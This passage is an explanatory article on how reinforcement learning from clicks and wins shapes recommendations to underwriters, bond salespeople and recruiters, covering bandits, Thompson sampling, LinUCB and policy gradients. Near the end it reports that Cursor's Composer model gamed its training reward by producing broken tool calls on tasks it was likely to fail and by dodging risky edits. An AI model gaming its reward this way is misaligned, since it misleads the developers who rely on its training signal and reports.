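# Reinforcement learning for recommendation: how click and win feedback shapes which options a system surfaces to human decision-makers

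## A system that suggests and a person who decides

A recommender system picks a few items out of many and shows them to a person. The best-known ones serve consumers and pick films, songs or posts. Others serve people who choose on behalf of an organisation, such as an insurance underwriter deciding which applications to quote, a bond salesperson deciding whom to call, or a recruiter deciding whom to contact. Some of these systems learn from what the person does next. If the person opens a suggestion, the system records a success, and a larger one if the suggestion ends in a deal. It then ranks similar suggestions higher in the next batch. This kind of learning, by trial and reward, is called reinforcement learning.

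Such a ranking is useful to underwriters, who decide which applications for insurance deserve a quote and set the price. Brokers send them far more applications than they can work through. Velocity Risk, a commercial property insurer, was receiving over 50,000 a year by 2023, or about 200 per working day, according to *Velocity Risk drives dramatic efficiency and growth through winnability and appetite* (2024), a case study by its software supplier, Federato. Its staff handled them in the order they arrived. By early 2023 the average application waited more than 20 days for a quote, and underwriters spent much of their time screening business that did little for the company or that it was unlikely to win.

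### What Federato has described

Federato sells a platform that ranks applications for underwriters, and its two founders have publicly described how the ranking learns. Will Ross, the chief executive, gave an example in an article after the 2023 InsureTech Connect conference. An underwriter wants to win $10 million of new business in Texas with low hurricane risk, so the system shows Texas accounts with low hurricane scores. Ross thinks the underwriter can tell by instinct which of those accounts are winnable, so a click on one gives the algorithm positive feedback, and it learns to show more accounts like it. If the underwriter then wins the account and the win helps meet the portfolio goals, the algorithm gets "even more positive feedback". Over time, Ross expects the list to surface accounts that the underwriter might otherwise have spent hours finding in "hundreds of inbound emails".

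William Steenbergen, Federato's chief technology officer, gave Steve McOrmond (2023) the textbook description of reinforcement learning in *Underwriting Tech Deep Dive*. The method trains an agent, which chooses actions, to find the best one in a given environment, using a reward function that scores each action. At Federato, the agent is the platform, and its action is to recommend that an underwriter look at certain opportunities. The environment is the insurer's whole portfolio. Executives define the reward function by describing what good and bad portfolios look like. Steenbergen said that defining "best" is usually the most difficult part of the method.

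The two descriptions don't quite match. In Ross's, an underwriter's click earns reward by itself, while Steenbergen's ties reward to the state of the portfolio and doesn't mention clicks. They are compatible if clicks are an early signal and the portfolio is the final measure, but neither founder said how much a click counts relative to a win. Steenbergen's version also leaves out the underwriter. A recommendation changes nothing in the portfolio until an underwriter takes it up and a customer accepts the quote, so from the platform's side the underwriter is also part of the environment, and the first part to respond.

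All of this is a vendor's account of its own product. Federato has published measured results, but for a simpler mechanism. Velocity began using the platform in September 2023 and came to sort applications by two scores: winnability, the estimated chance that an application ends in a sale, and appetite, its fit with what the insurer wants to hold. Underwriters start the day with the applications that score high on both. Federato reported that within two months the average time to a quote fell 89%, from 21 days and 11 hours to 2 days and 8 hours. Velocity's president of claims and operations said the share of high-appetite business among policies sold rose 3.7-fold. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, though a quiet quarter is unlikely to explain a ninefold drop in waiting time. The 3.7-fold rise is weaker evidence of learning, because an insurer that handles high-appetite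 applications first will almost automatically sell more high-appetite business.

The sorting does not need clicks either. According to Federato (2025), the insurer's own rules determine appetite, and models estimate winnability using loss history, brokers' response times and the past success of quotes. Past wins therefore affect the ranking, but Federato's explanation does not include underwriters' clicks or reinforcement learning.

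Other published figures have even less support. Federato's home page, *Better decisioning built in, not bolted on*, advertises a 50% increase in the hit ratio (the share of quotes that the insurer wins) but gives no method. In *Will Ross, CEO of Federato*, the podcast host Alex Bond cites an unnamed client with the same 89% cut in time to quote, whose high-appetite selection rose from 1 in 10 to 6 in 10 within 90 days, which would be a sixfold rise, compared with 3.7-fold at Velocity. A second vendor, Kalepa, does credit a "Reinforcement Learning model" in *Prioritize Profits* with finding the submissions most likely to sell, and promises a 5–15% increase in the rate of sales, again without giving a method. None of these figures isolates what learning from clicks and wins adds to a ranking.

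Federato's click-and-win description dates from around 2023, and the later statements cited here do not repeat it. Carrier Management (2025) reported the launch of AI agents that assess and quote risks, together with Control Tower, a tool for steering the portfolio in real time. In Crowdfund Insider's *Federato’s Will Ross is Uberizing Insurance* (2026), Ross used the phrase "reinforcing loop" for an AI that helps the underwriter choose better by asking all 100 possible questions about a file, where an underwriter would pick ten. Federato's *Why AI won’t ruin insurers’ secret sauce* (2026) describes leaders setting the appetite and AI agents following it, and does not mention clicks or reinforcement learning. The ranking may still learn from clicks and wins, as none of these statements withdraws the earlier description.

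### Once round the loop

Take a morning with 200 open applications. The numbers are only an illustration, since neither founder gave any.

1. The system scores every application from what it knows so far: location, size, broker, the present state of the portfolio.
2. It shows the underwriter the ten with the highest scores. Each application is an option, the general word for anything the system can recommend, and each occasion on which it puts an option in front of the decision-maker is a showing.
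3. The underwriter clicks on four of them, which means opening them and starting work.
4. Two of the four become wins. The customer accepts the quote and the insurer has made a sale, or in marketing language a conversion.
5. The insurer looks at what each win does to its whole collection of business, the portfolio impact. One is a warehouse far inland, and it helps. The other stands on a stretch of coast where the insurer already has too much at stake.
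6. The system turns all this into numbers and retrains, and the next morning's scores come out differently.

The reward is the number the system attaches to each showing, and training pushes the system to make it as large as possible. Suppose a click earns 1 point, a win earns 10 more, and portfolio impact adds as many as 5 or subtracts as many as 8. The two applications that the underwriter opened and lost earn 1 each. The warehouse and the coastal building were both sales, but the warehouse earns 16 because it helps the portfolio, while the coastal building earns only 3 because it hurts it. As Ross put it in Federato's *Profiles in Risk Podcast*, "No risk is good or bad in isolation". The six applications that the underwriter ignored earn 0. The 190 that never made the list have no reward, rather than a reward of 0, because the system has no way to find out whether the underwriter would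 have wanted any of them.

A policy is the rule that turns the information a system has into a choice of options to show. Here the policy is "show the ten highest scores", and retraining changes it by changing the scores. A system that always follows that rule gets no direct feedback on the other 190 applications. Exploration means showing an option partly to learn about it, even though another looks better on present evidence. The drawback is that the exploratory option takes a place on the list from one that looked more promising. Without exploration, the system learns only from its own past choices, and the range of what it shows can shrink.

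The mathematics depends heavily on how far ahead the system looks. A contextual bandit chooses an option based on the situation, sees the reward for that option only, and assumes that the choice does not affect later situations. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them learns about a machine only by pulling its arm. Full reinforcement learning allows the current choice to change later situations, so the system may pass up a good reward now to get better ones later.

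The bandit's assumption that each decision leaves later ones unaffected is not strictly true in underwriting. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (Young, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) points out that insurers often aim for a specific portfolio. Each policy sold on a coastal building makes the next one less desirable. But one small sale barely changes a large portfolio, and where that holds, a bandit is nearly right and much easier to train. Ross's Texas example seems to describe a bandit, while Steenbergen's account, which treats the portfolio as the environment, seems to describe full reinforcement learning. Bandits are a simple case of reinforcement learning, so the founders' use of that term is fair either way.

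### "Human feedback" as a label

Ross's longer label for the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is harder to justify. Ross gives ChatGPT as the familiar example. In work on language models, the term usually means training in two stages. First, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those picks. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They need the reward model because answers don't come with scores.

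Ross's own definition, in which a person picks the better of several responses, fits the language-model sense, but the Texas example doesn't. The underwriter opens a file because there is work to do, and that behaviour itself is the reward. Nobody asks the underwriter which of two applications was the better recommendation. Nor does anyone ask for a comparison in another of Ross's examples, where the system suggests a follow-up question about an application and counts an answer in the box as positive feedback. A win is even further from the language-model sense, because it depends on a customer who has never seen the list. In defence of the label, clicking on four applications out of ten is a kind of comparison, and a vendor could train a reward model on such clicks, though Ross doesn't mention one.

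Recommender researchers have an older and better-fitting term, implicit feedback. *History-Augmented Collaborative Filtering for Financial Recommendations* (2021) applies it to a tool for bank salespeople, because the bank knows which products its clients ask about but not what they think of them.

Bond sales have much the same loop, but the options are clients to call. *Optimal client recommendation for market makers in illiquid financial products* (Hendricks and Roberts, 2017) describes a ranked list of clients for sales traders, built from BNP Paribas records. A call can prompt a client to request a quote, which the bank then wins or loses, as described in *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (Marín, Ardanza-Trevijano and Sabio, 2025). In recruiting, the options are candidates. *In-Session Personalization for Talent Search* (2018) describes a bandit that updates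 after the recruiter's verdict on each candidate. The LinkedIn product in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) also predicts whether the candidate will answer the recruiter's message.

### How this differs from a video feed

Steenbergen's other example, YouTube's video recommendations, is a closer comparison, because a feed also shows a few things out of many and learns from what people do with them. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes an experimental ranker that had to predict whether a member would click on a post, like it or comment on it. The actual responses tend to arrive quickly, in enormous numbers, and from the person the feed is for, none of which is true of recommendations to underwriters.

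Velocity's target was for each underwriter to have quoted the best three or four deals by noon. At four a morning, that makes about a thousand quotes per underwriter in a working year, while a popular feed can collect a thousand clicks in seconds. A video also builds up its own record as more people watch it, whereas an application is quoted or refused once, so the system can learn only about kinds of application, and from little data. Recruiting has a similar shortage. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) addresses it by training a small language model on relevance labels generated by another language model, without the large logs of user behaviour that neural rankers usually need.

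Mistakes also do more harm in underwriting than on a video site. A viewer can swipe past a dull video, but an underwriter can spend hours on a poor application. In a 2025 survey by Federato, which has an interest in the result, underwriters spent 26% of their time on deals that never became sales. The worst mistake is winning a deal that the insurer comes to regret, because it then has to pay the claims. Exploration is therefore harder to justify to an insurer than to a video site.

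The outcomes also arrive slowly. A sale can take weeks, and whether it was a good sale depends on claims that may come a year later or not at all. A system that waited for these outcomes would hardly learn anything, so it has to rely on earlier signals in their place (proxy rewards), and the click is the earliest of these.

An underwriter commits the insurer's capital under the insurer's rules, whereas a person watching videos chooses for their own enjoyment. The underwriter's habits, favourite brokers and perhaps a bonus also influence the choice. A junior underwriter at Velocity welcomed the system as a way to stay "aligned with my organization's preferences and goals". Managers have an interest in adherence, which is how often the decision-maker follows the recommendation. Federato now advertises that insurers can see where underwriters deviate from the AI's recommendations and use this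 to work out whether the strategy or the team needs correcting. Such monitoring may be sensible management, but it complicates the learning, because an underwriter who knows that managers are watching has a reason to click on whatever the system puts at the top. In a loop like the one Ross described, that click then counts as evidence that the suggestion was good.

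## What clicks and wins measure

Pressure from managers is not the only thing that can distort clicks, and wins also have mixed causes. The insurer wants business worth having, which clicks and wins both measure imperfectly.

Suppose an insurer's system chooses among three classes of business. Class A is familiar property risks, class B is contractors, and class C is a line the insurer has just started to sell. The figures below are invented. Value means what a win is worth to the insurer after accounting for claims and its effect on the portfolio, with a class A win set at 1.

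| Class | Clicks per showing | Wins per click | Value per win | Wins per showing | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar property | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B: contractors | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| C: new line | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The last two columns come from multiplication. A class A application has a 0.50 chance of a click and then a 0.30 chance of a win, which makes 0.15 wins per showing. Over a thousand showings, class A brings the most clicks (500, against 400 for B and 200 for C), class B brings the most wins (160, against 150 for A and 80 for C), and class C brings the most value (320 units, against 150 for A and 80 for B). A system that learns from clicks will therefore favour A and one that learns from wins will favour B, but both will rank C last. At a real insurer the three measures might agree, in which case the choice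 of signal would matter little.

### What goes into a click

Underwriters click on applications that interest them, but one who has quoted warehouses for ten years will also open the next warehouse out of habit. Underwriters also favor short files with complete loss records, which take less work than thick ones with gaps. They open odd applications out of curiosity, with no plan to quote them. Screen position and deference to the system also affect clicks. In the example, class C's low click rate could mean that the applications are poor or just that nobody on the team knows the line yet, and the click record would look the same either way.

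Some clicks would also have happened without the recommendation. The best evidence for this comes from shoppers. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used Amazon browsing records to find products whose traffic suddenly jumped, and measured how many extra visits this brought to the products recommended beside them. It estimated that those recommendations caused at most about a quarter of the clicks they received. The share could be higher or lower for underwriters, but an application sits in the inbox whether or not the system lists it, and an underwriter would probably have opened a familiar risk from a favourite broker anyway.

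### What goes into a win

A win depends partly on the price and on what competitors offered, even though money changing hands makes it look like firmer evidence than a click. On Bloomberg's platform for corporate bonds, a client asks up to six dealers to price a bond, then trades with the one that offers the best price or doesn't trade at all. *The behavior of dealers and clients on the European corporate bond market* (Fermanian, Guéant and Pu, 2015) analyses the requests that BNP Paribas received this way over nearly two years. Of 209,069 requests to buy, the bank won 44,745 and rivals won 116,662, while 47,662 ended without a trade. The bank's hit ratio was 21% of all requests, or 28% counting only those that led to a trade with any dealer.

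BNP Paribas won 35% of requests when the client had asked one other dealer, and 19% when the client had asked five. A system that learned from these wins would come to favor clients who ask fewer dealers, whether or not they were better clients. In at least 40% of the requests that rivals won, BNP Paribas had matched the winning price or come second, but a record of only wins and losses scores these quotes 0, the same as quotes that had no chance of winning.

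Requests that end without a trade are ambiguous in another way. The client may have disliked every price or only wanted to find out what the bond was worth, and Marín and colleagues point out that the dealer can't see which. They tried to predict wins using 102,437 requests for European government bonds at the Spanish bank BBVA, which won 5,738 of them. Their models used the bank's own price and the number of competing dealers, but not the competitors' prices. Given one request the bank won and one it didn't, the best model scored the won request higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

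Insurance brokers consider more than price when choosing an insurer. The GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), a report by British actuaries, includes a survey of 33 brokers. They ranked price as the most important factor, followed by coverage, the client's preference and the relationship with the insurer, but only 11 said they always chose the cheapest insurer. Typically, 55% gave an insurer one chance to improve its quote and 39% gave two or more, so an underwriter who follows up can win business that a busier colleague would lose. The sample is small, but it suggests that a win partly measures the underwriter's persistence and contacts.

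### Business that would have come anyway

A bond salesperson who wants to sell a particular bond has to decide which clients to call. Some of them would have bought it without a call. Marín and colleagues therefore define the effect of a call as a difference:

effect = (chance of a win if the salesperson calls) − (chance of a win if the salesperson doesn't call)

In another invented example, a loyal client would trade 30% of the time without a call and 32% with one, while a less active client would go from 5% to 15%. A system that learns from wins after calls will send the salesperson to the loyal client, because 32% is higher than 15%. But that call raises the chance of a trade by only 2 percentage points, while calling the less active client would raise it by 10. Marín and colleagues recommend choosing clients for whom both the chance of a win and the effect of the call are high.

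Marín and colleagues split the effect of a call into two parts, which are how much the call raises the chance that a client asks for a price and the chance that a client who asks accepts the price. Multiplying the two gives the effect, provided that a call changes only whether the client asks. They also argue that a bank can estimate the first part from past records by comparing similar clients who did and did not get a call. This works if the bank's own wish to trade the bond is the only thing that both prompts calls and brings in requests. That assumption seems optimistic, because a good salesperson calls the clients who sounded keen last week, so the estimate would include trades that were already likely without the call. Marín and colleagues did not measure the effect, and they note that detailed records of calls are scarce even inside banks.

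In underwriting, too, winning an account is no evidence that the list helped if the underwriter would have found the account in the inbox by nine o'clock anyway.

### When the hit ratio becomes a target

Dealers sometimes have reason to chase wins for their own sake. Barzykin and Ciceri (2026), in *Bond Market Making with a Hit-Ratio Target*, explain that clients look at dealers' past hit ratios when they choose whom to ask. The two authors, who work at HSBC, add a target for the hit ratio to the dealer's pricing problem. In the usual problem, the dealer quotes a price some distance from the middle of the market. A larger distance earns more on each trade but wins fewer trades, and each trade changes the stock of bonds that the dealer has to carry. To this they add a penalty for missing the target:

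penalty = ½ κW(r − r\*)²

r is the hit ratio weighted by trade size, r\* is the target, W is the volume that clients ask about, and κ (kappa) sets how much the dealer cares about the target. Winning one more unit of volume raises r by 1/W and so reduces the penalty by ξ (xi) = κ(r\* − r), which acts as a bonus on every unit won. When r is below the target, the bonus leads the dealer to quote better prices than profit alone would justify, and when r is above it, the bonus is negative and the dealer quotes worse prices.

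Barzykin and Ciceri tested this on a single bond with a 10% target. The weight κ controlled the expected hit ratio, and they note that spending more on the target generally reduces profit. A dealer can set different targets for different groups of clients, but the bonus per unit is the same for everyone within a group.

In *Quality-Adjusted Hit-Ratio Targeting in Corporate Bond Market Making*, Niang (2026) objects to using the same hit-ratio target for every client. Some clients know things about a bond that the dealer doesn't and buy shortly before its price rises, so the dealer loses money by selling to them. A uniform target makes the dealer offer these clients better prices along with everyone else, subsidising trades that lose money.

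Niang would instead count each win according to its quality. The dealer first measures how far the price moved against it after each trade. It then subtracts whatever observable causes explain, such as a move in the whole credit market or demand from index funds. The remainder, averaged over trades of one kind, is the "residual toxicity" χ (chi), and it determines the weight of a win:

w = exp(−γχ)

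γ (gamma) sets how strongly quality counts. If γ is 0, every win has weight 1, which gives the ordinary hit ratio. If γχ is 1, a win has weight 0.37, so it counts about a third as much as a harmless one. The quality-adjusted hit ratio is the weighted volume won divided by the weighted volume requested. The bonus on a trade also shrinks from ξ to wξ, and the dealer adds χ to its price. The subtraction protects clients who buy visibly cheap bonds. These clients also seem to beat the dealer, but only because its price left out public information.

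Niang tested the idea on 20 synthetic euro bonds with two main kinds of client, one harmless and one toxic. Each pricing rule ran at five targets between 4% and 12%, with 300 simulated paths of five trading days for each. A dealer can miss its target, so Niang compares profits at the same attained quality-adjusted hit ratio, interpolating between the simulated results. Converted to euros per day, some of the results are:

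| Attained quality-adjusted hit ratio | Profit with plain target | Profit with quality-adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14% | €732 | €1,373 |
| 6.20% | −€738 | €652 |
| 8.26% | −€2,695 | −€468 |
| 9.64% | −€4,285 | −€1,422 |

The quality-adjusted rule does better throughout, and its advantage grows with the hit ratio. It still loses money when the target hit ratio is high.

Not all of the advantage comes from the weights. The quality-adjusted rule in the table also used forecasts of bond returns, but these seem to matter little. In a separate run with the target at 8%, the rule earned €525 a day with the forecasts and €454 without them, while the plain rule lost €1,432 a day at a somewhat higher hit ratio. The extra charge for toxic clients may account for more of the gain. The plain rule won toxic requests about as often as harmless ones (7.5% against 7.3%), which suggests that it charged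 toxic clients nothing extra.

In the same run, a dealer with no hit-ratio target earned €504 a day, almost as much as the quality-adjusted rule, but had a quality-adjusted hit ratio of 4.8% instead of 6.6%. The most profitable rule earned €822 a day by winning very few requests. So the case for any target depends on the future requests that a good hit ratio attracts. Neither paper models those, because both assume that requests arrive at a fixed rate however often the dealer wins.

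Niang acknowledges that the data are synthetic and test a mechanism without estimating its size at any real dealer, and that a uniform hit-ratio target does harm only where wins differ in quality. The simulation included toxic clients by design, so the direction of the result is not very surprising.

Both papers are about prices, but the argument also applies to recommendations. A system that earns the same reward for every win is using a flat bonus like ξ. In the insurer's example, a class C win is worth eight times as much as a class B win, but a flat bonus rewards both equally.

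### The winner's curse

A win can also be a sign of a mistake. When several insurers estimate the claims on the same building, each makes some error. A customer who takes the cheapest quote tends to pick the insurer that underestimated the claims most. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The GIRO Working Party simulated identical insurers that all want claims to come to 70% of premiums. Their quotes vary randomly around the right price of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so none is biased. A lone insurer gets its 70%. With two insurers, claims come to 74.2% of premiums on the business won, and with ten they come to 82.8%, because the average winning quote falls to 84.57. Insurers can learn from this and raise their prices until claims are back at 70% of premiums, but the ratio rises again when another competitor arrives, even if no insurer changes its prices.

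Smith (2024), in *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory*, describes two insurers quoting for a company's workers' compensation cover. Each rates the risk with a number s between 0 and 1. The true cost is $1.50 per $100 of payroll plus the average of the two ratings, which comes to $2.00 on average. If each insurer trusts its own rating and quotes 1.50 + s, the lower quote averages about $1.83, and the winner loses 8.3% of the expected cost. Half of that loss comes from overconfidence, because an insurer that knows only its own rating should expect the other's to be average and estimate the cost at 1.75 + s/2. If both quoted that estimate, the winner would still lose 4.2%, and this remaining loss is the winner's curse.

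Smith shows that the insurers should quote 2.00 + s/2 instead. A customer who looks as safe as possible then pays $2.00 instead of the naive quote of $1.50. One who looks as risky as possible pays $2.50 under either rule. The safest-looking customers get the largest increase because they are the ones whose risk the underwriter is most likely to have underestimated.

*Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms With Finite Assets* (2020) distinguishes adverse selection from the winner's curse. The winner's curse arises even when all insurers are equally well informed, whereas adverse selection requires someone to know more than the insurer does. The cyber insurer At-Bay gives a numerical example in which one insurer can tell safe customers from risky ones and a second can't. The first attracts the safe customers with lower prices and makes a profit of 750, while the second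 ends up with too many risky ones and loses 440. Niang's toxic clients do similar damage in bond trading, but there it is the customer who knows more.

Both problems can mislead a system that learns from wins. An insurer wins most easily where its prices are too low, so the system records many wins there and recommends more of that business. Class B's win rate of 0.40 might mean that the insurer is good at serving contractors, or that it charges them too little. The insurer can't tell which until the claims come in, much later.

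Rewarding estimated value instead of wins also creates a winner's curse. A system that picks the ten highest-scoring applications out of 200 will tend to pick ones it has overrated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model is accurate overall and its training data come from random decisions, yet none of the gain it predicts from the best-looking choice is real. That choice lies where data are sparse and the model's errors are large.

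Class C is in that position because a new line has little history. The GIRO Working Party advises particular care with new lines, since a newcomer's prices are probably less certain than its competitors'. The example assumes that a class C win is worth 4, but a real insurer would have to estimate that value from a few policies. If the true value were 2, class C would still come first, by 0.16 to 0.15 per showing, but at 1.5 class A would overtake it.

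## How each response changes the next ranking

Class C's short record also affects whether the insurer ever learns more about the new line. Suppose the system counts only wins and has one place left on tomorrow's list. It has shown class A 30 times, with 5 wins, and class C 5 times, with none.

### Ranking by average

The simplest method ranks each class by its raw average, which is its wins divided by its showings. Class A has an average of 0.17 and class C has 0, so class A gets the place. Class C will never overtake class A, because class C's average can't rise without a showing, and class A's average can fall but can't reach 0 with 5 wins on record.

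Five showings are weak evidence for a permanent judgment about a class. In the invented example, class C's true rate was 0.08 wins per showing, and at that rate five showings produce no wins about 66% of the time.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, call methods of this kind greedy. They simulated three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the greedy method did not always end up with the best one. If the 70% option succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises above the starting estimate of 0.5 for the other two. Further tries bring its estimate to around 0.7, which is still higher than 0.5, so the method can keep choosing it. A common fix is to pick an option at random in a small share of cases, but this tests options that are almost certainly bad as often as options that nobody has tested properly.

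### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from work on clinical trials in 1933, replaces the average with a random guess that varies more when there is less data. For each class the system keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of every possible win rate between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior, the system starts by treating all win rates as equally plausible. After that, the curve depends only on two counts:

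curve = Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses)

Class A's curve is Beta(6, 26), which is narrow and has a mean of 0.19. Class C's is Beta(1, 6), which is wide and has a mean of 0.14. To fill the place, the system draws one number at random from each curve and shows the class with the higher number. It then adds 1 to that class's wins or losses, depending on the result.

A draw from class C's curve exceeds a given number a with probability (1 − a)⁶. Averaging this over class A's curve gives the chance that class C comes first:

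(26 × 27 × 28 × 29 × 30 × 31) / (32 × 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37) ≈ 0.32

Thompson sampling puts class C above class A about 32% of the time. If class C won on its next showing, the figure would rise to 62%. If it lost, the figure would drop to 27%, and then to 14% after four more losses in a row.

Russo and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling chooses an option with a probability equal to the chance, on present evidence, that it is the best. In their example, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks the third 18% of the time and the second practically never, because a thousand tries have already ruled it out as the best.

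The reward can also include how much a win is worth. If the system multiplies each draw by the value of a win, which was 1 for class A and 4 for class C, class C comes first about 75% of the time. Ranking by the raw average would still put class C last, because four times its average of 0 is 0. The method assumes that win rates stay fixed, but they change if a competitor cuts its prices, so an insurer would have to give older results less weight.

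### Upper confidence bounds

Instead of drawing at random from the plausible range, a system can rank each option by the top of that range. An option then scores well either because it has done well or because little is known about it. LinUCB, a method that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed for Yahoo's front page, does this while taking the situation into account. It shows the option k with the highest score:

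score(k) = xᵀθₖ + α √(xᵀMₖ⁻¹x)

- x is a list of numbers describing the situation, such as the size of a building, its distance from the coast and the underwriter's experience.
- θₖ (theta) is a list of weights that the system has fitted to past showings of option k. xᵀθₖ multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the predicted reward.
- Mₖ is a matrix that records the situations in which the system has shown option k. It starts as the identity matrix, and each showing adds xxᵀ to it.
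- The square root measures how uncertain the prediction is. It shrinks as the system gathers showings in situations like the present one.
- α (alpha) sets how much the uncertainty counts. At 0 the method is greedy.

When x contains only one number, always equal to 1, the formula is easy to calculate by hand. Mₖ is then 1 plus the number of showings, and the predicted reward is the number of wins divided by Mₖ. If α is 1, class A scores 5/31 + 1/√31 = 0.34 and class C scores 0/6 + 1/√6 = 0.41, so class C gets the place. It keeps the place for three losing showings, after which its score is 0.33 and class A returns. If α were below about 0.7, class C would not get the place. Li and colleagues derive α from the desired confidence level, which gives about 2.4 for 95%, but they warn that this may be too cautious in practice.

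When x contains more numbers, the uncertainty depends on the case. An insurer that has quoted hundreds of warehouses may still get a high uncertainty term for one on the coast if nearly all the others were inland.

In a test on over 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer. This is encouraging for insurers, who have little data, but the evidence comes from news readers.

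Uncertain cases also matter when the system fills a list of ten. LinUCB produces the same ranking until new results arrive, and wins can take weeks, so it could fill list after list with class C before there is any evidence that this works. Thompson sampling mixes the classes from the start. It also gives each option a known probability of being shown, which helps with later learning from the records.

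### Policy gradients

Thompson sampling and LinUCB estimate how good each option is and then choose. A policy gradient method skips the estimate and adjusts the probabilities of showing options directly. After each showing, it changes the policy's parameters θ, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities:

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the option shown, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy shows that option. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes the option more likely next time. The reward is r, and the step size is η (eta).

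Suppose the policy shows class A with probability 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%, and computes these from one adjustable score per class. It happens to show class C. With a step size of 0.5, the probabilities become:

| Reward for the showing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| −1 | 66% | 29% | 5% |

A positive reward makes the option more likely and the others less likely, a negative reward does the reverse, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. So if ignored applications earn 0, as in the earlier example of a morning's list, ignoring one doesn't directly count against it. It becomes less likely only when other options earn positive rewards.

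Over many showings, the average push on a class's score equals the probability of showing the class times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. With the earlier figures, that average is coincidentally 0.146 for both wins and value. Class C's reward is 0.08 in wins and 0.32 in value, so training on wins lowers its score and training on value raises it. Either push is small because the policy shows class C only a tenth of the time.

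YouTube has used this method to choose among millions of videos. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) based rewards on signals such as clicks and watch time, and they note that videos with a reward of 0 don't contribute to the update. Their r includes later rewards from the same user, with less weight on distant ones, which makes it full reinforcement learning. The system learned from records from older versions, so it had to reweight those records to correct for which videos those versions had shown.

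### Accepted and rejected suggestions in a code editor

No insurer has published an account of a policy gradient at work, but the makers of Cursor, a code editor, have. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained it on these responses. They give a simplified version of the reward:

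- 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that the programmer rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the policy with the highest reward shows a suggestion above that threshold and shows nothing below it. Different rewards can set any other threshold. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would set it at 10%, which might suit an insurer that can accept opening nine losing files for each win. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

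The plain update is valid only for data from the current version of the policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can update the policy again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which makes this pace possible.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. A system that always shows an underwriter ten options can't improve in this way.

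Someone also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A 10-second delay is reasonable evidence that a programmer doesn't want a suggested line of code, but it wouldn't be evidence that an underwriter had rejected an insurance application, which they may leave until later in the day.

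Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

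Training also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Because those examples never earned a negative reward, Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as failures. At another point, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. An insurer could have the same problem if its system discarded applications that underwriters opened and then abandoned.

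According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's developers trained Copilot, a competing assistant, using another language model's grades of its suggestions as the reward instead of live user responses, which they used to test the result. Their combined model cut dismissed suggestions per user by about 10%, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Not showing an ignored suggestion again cut them by 22% without changing the model.

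Copilot also no longer applies a single standard to everyone. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes a setting that lets programmers choose low, medium or high eagerness. The setting affects how often Copilot makes suggestions and how large they are, and one model produces all three behaviours.

### Several options and one click

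Whether an underwriter clicks on an application depends on what else is in the list. An underwriter may open a thick cyber file when the other nine applications are poor, but not when one of them is a warehouse from a favourite broker. Strictly, the system should learn the value of whole lists, but there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 applications out of 200, too many to learn the value of each separately.

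Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid this problem with a method called SlateQ ("slate" is their word for a list). It breaks the value of a list into the values of its items:

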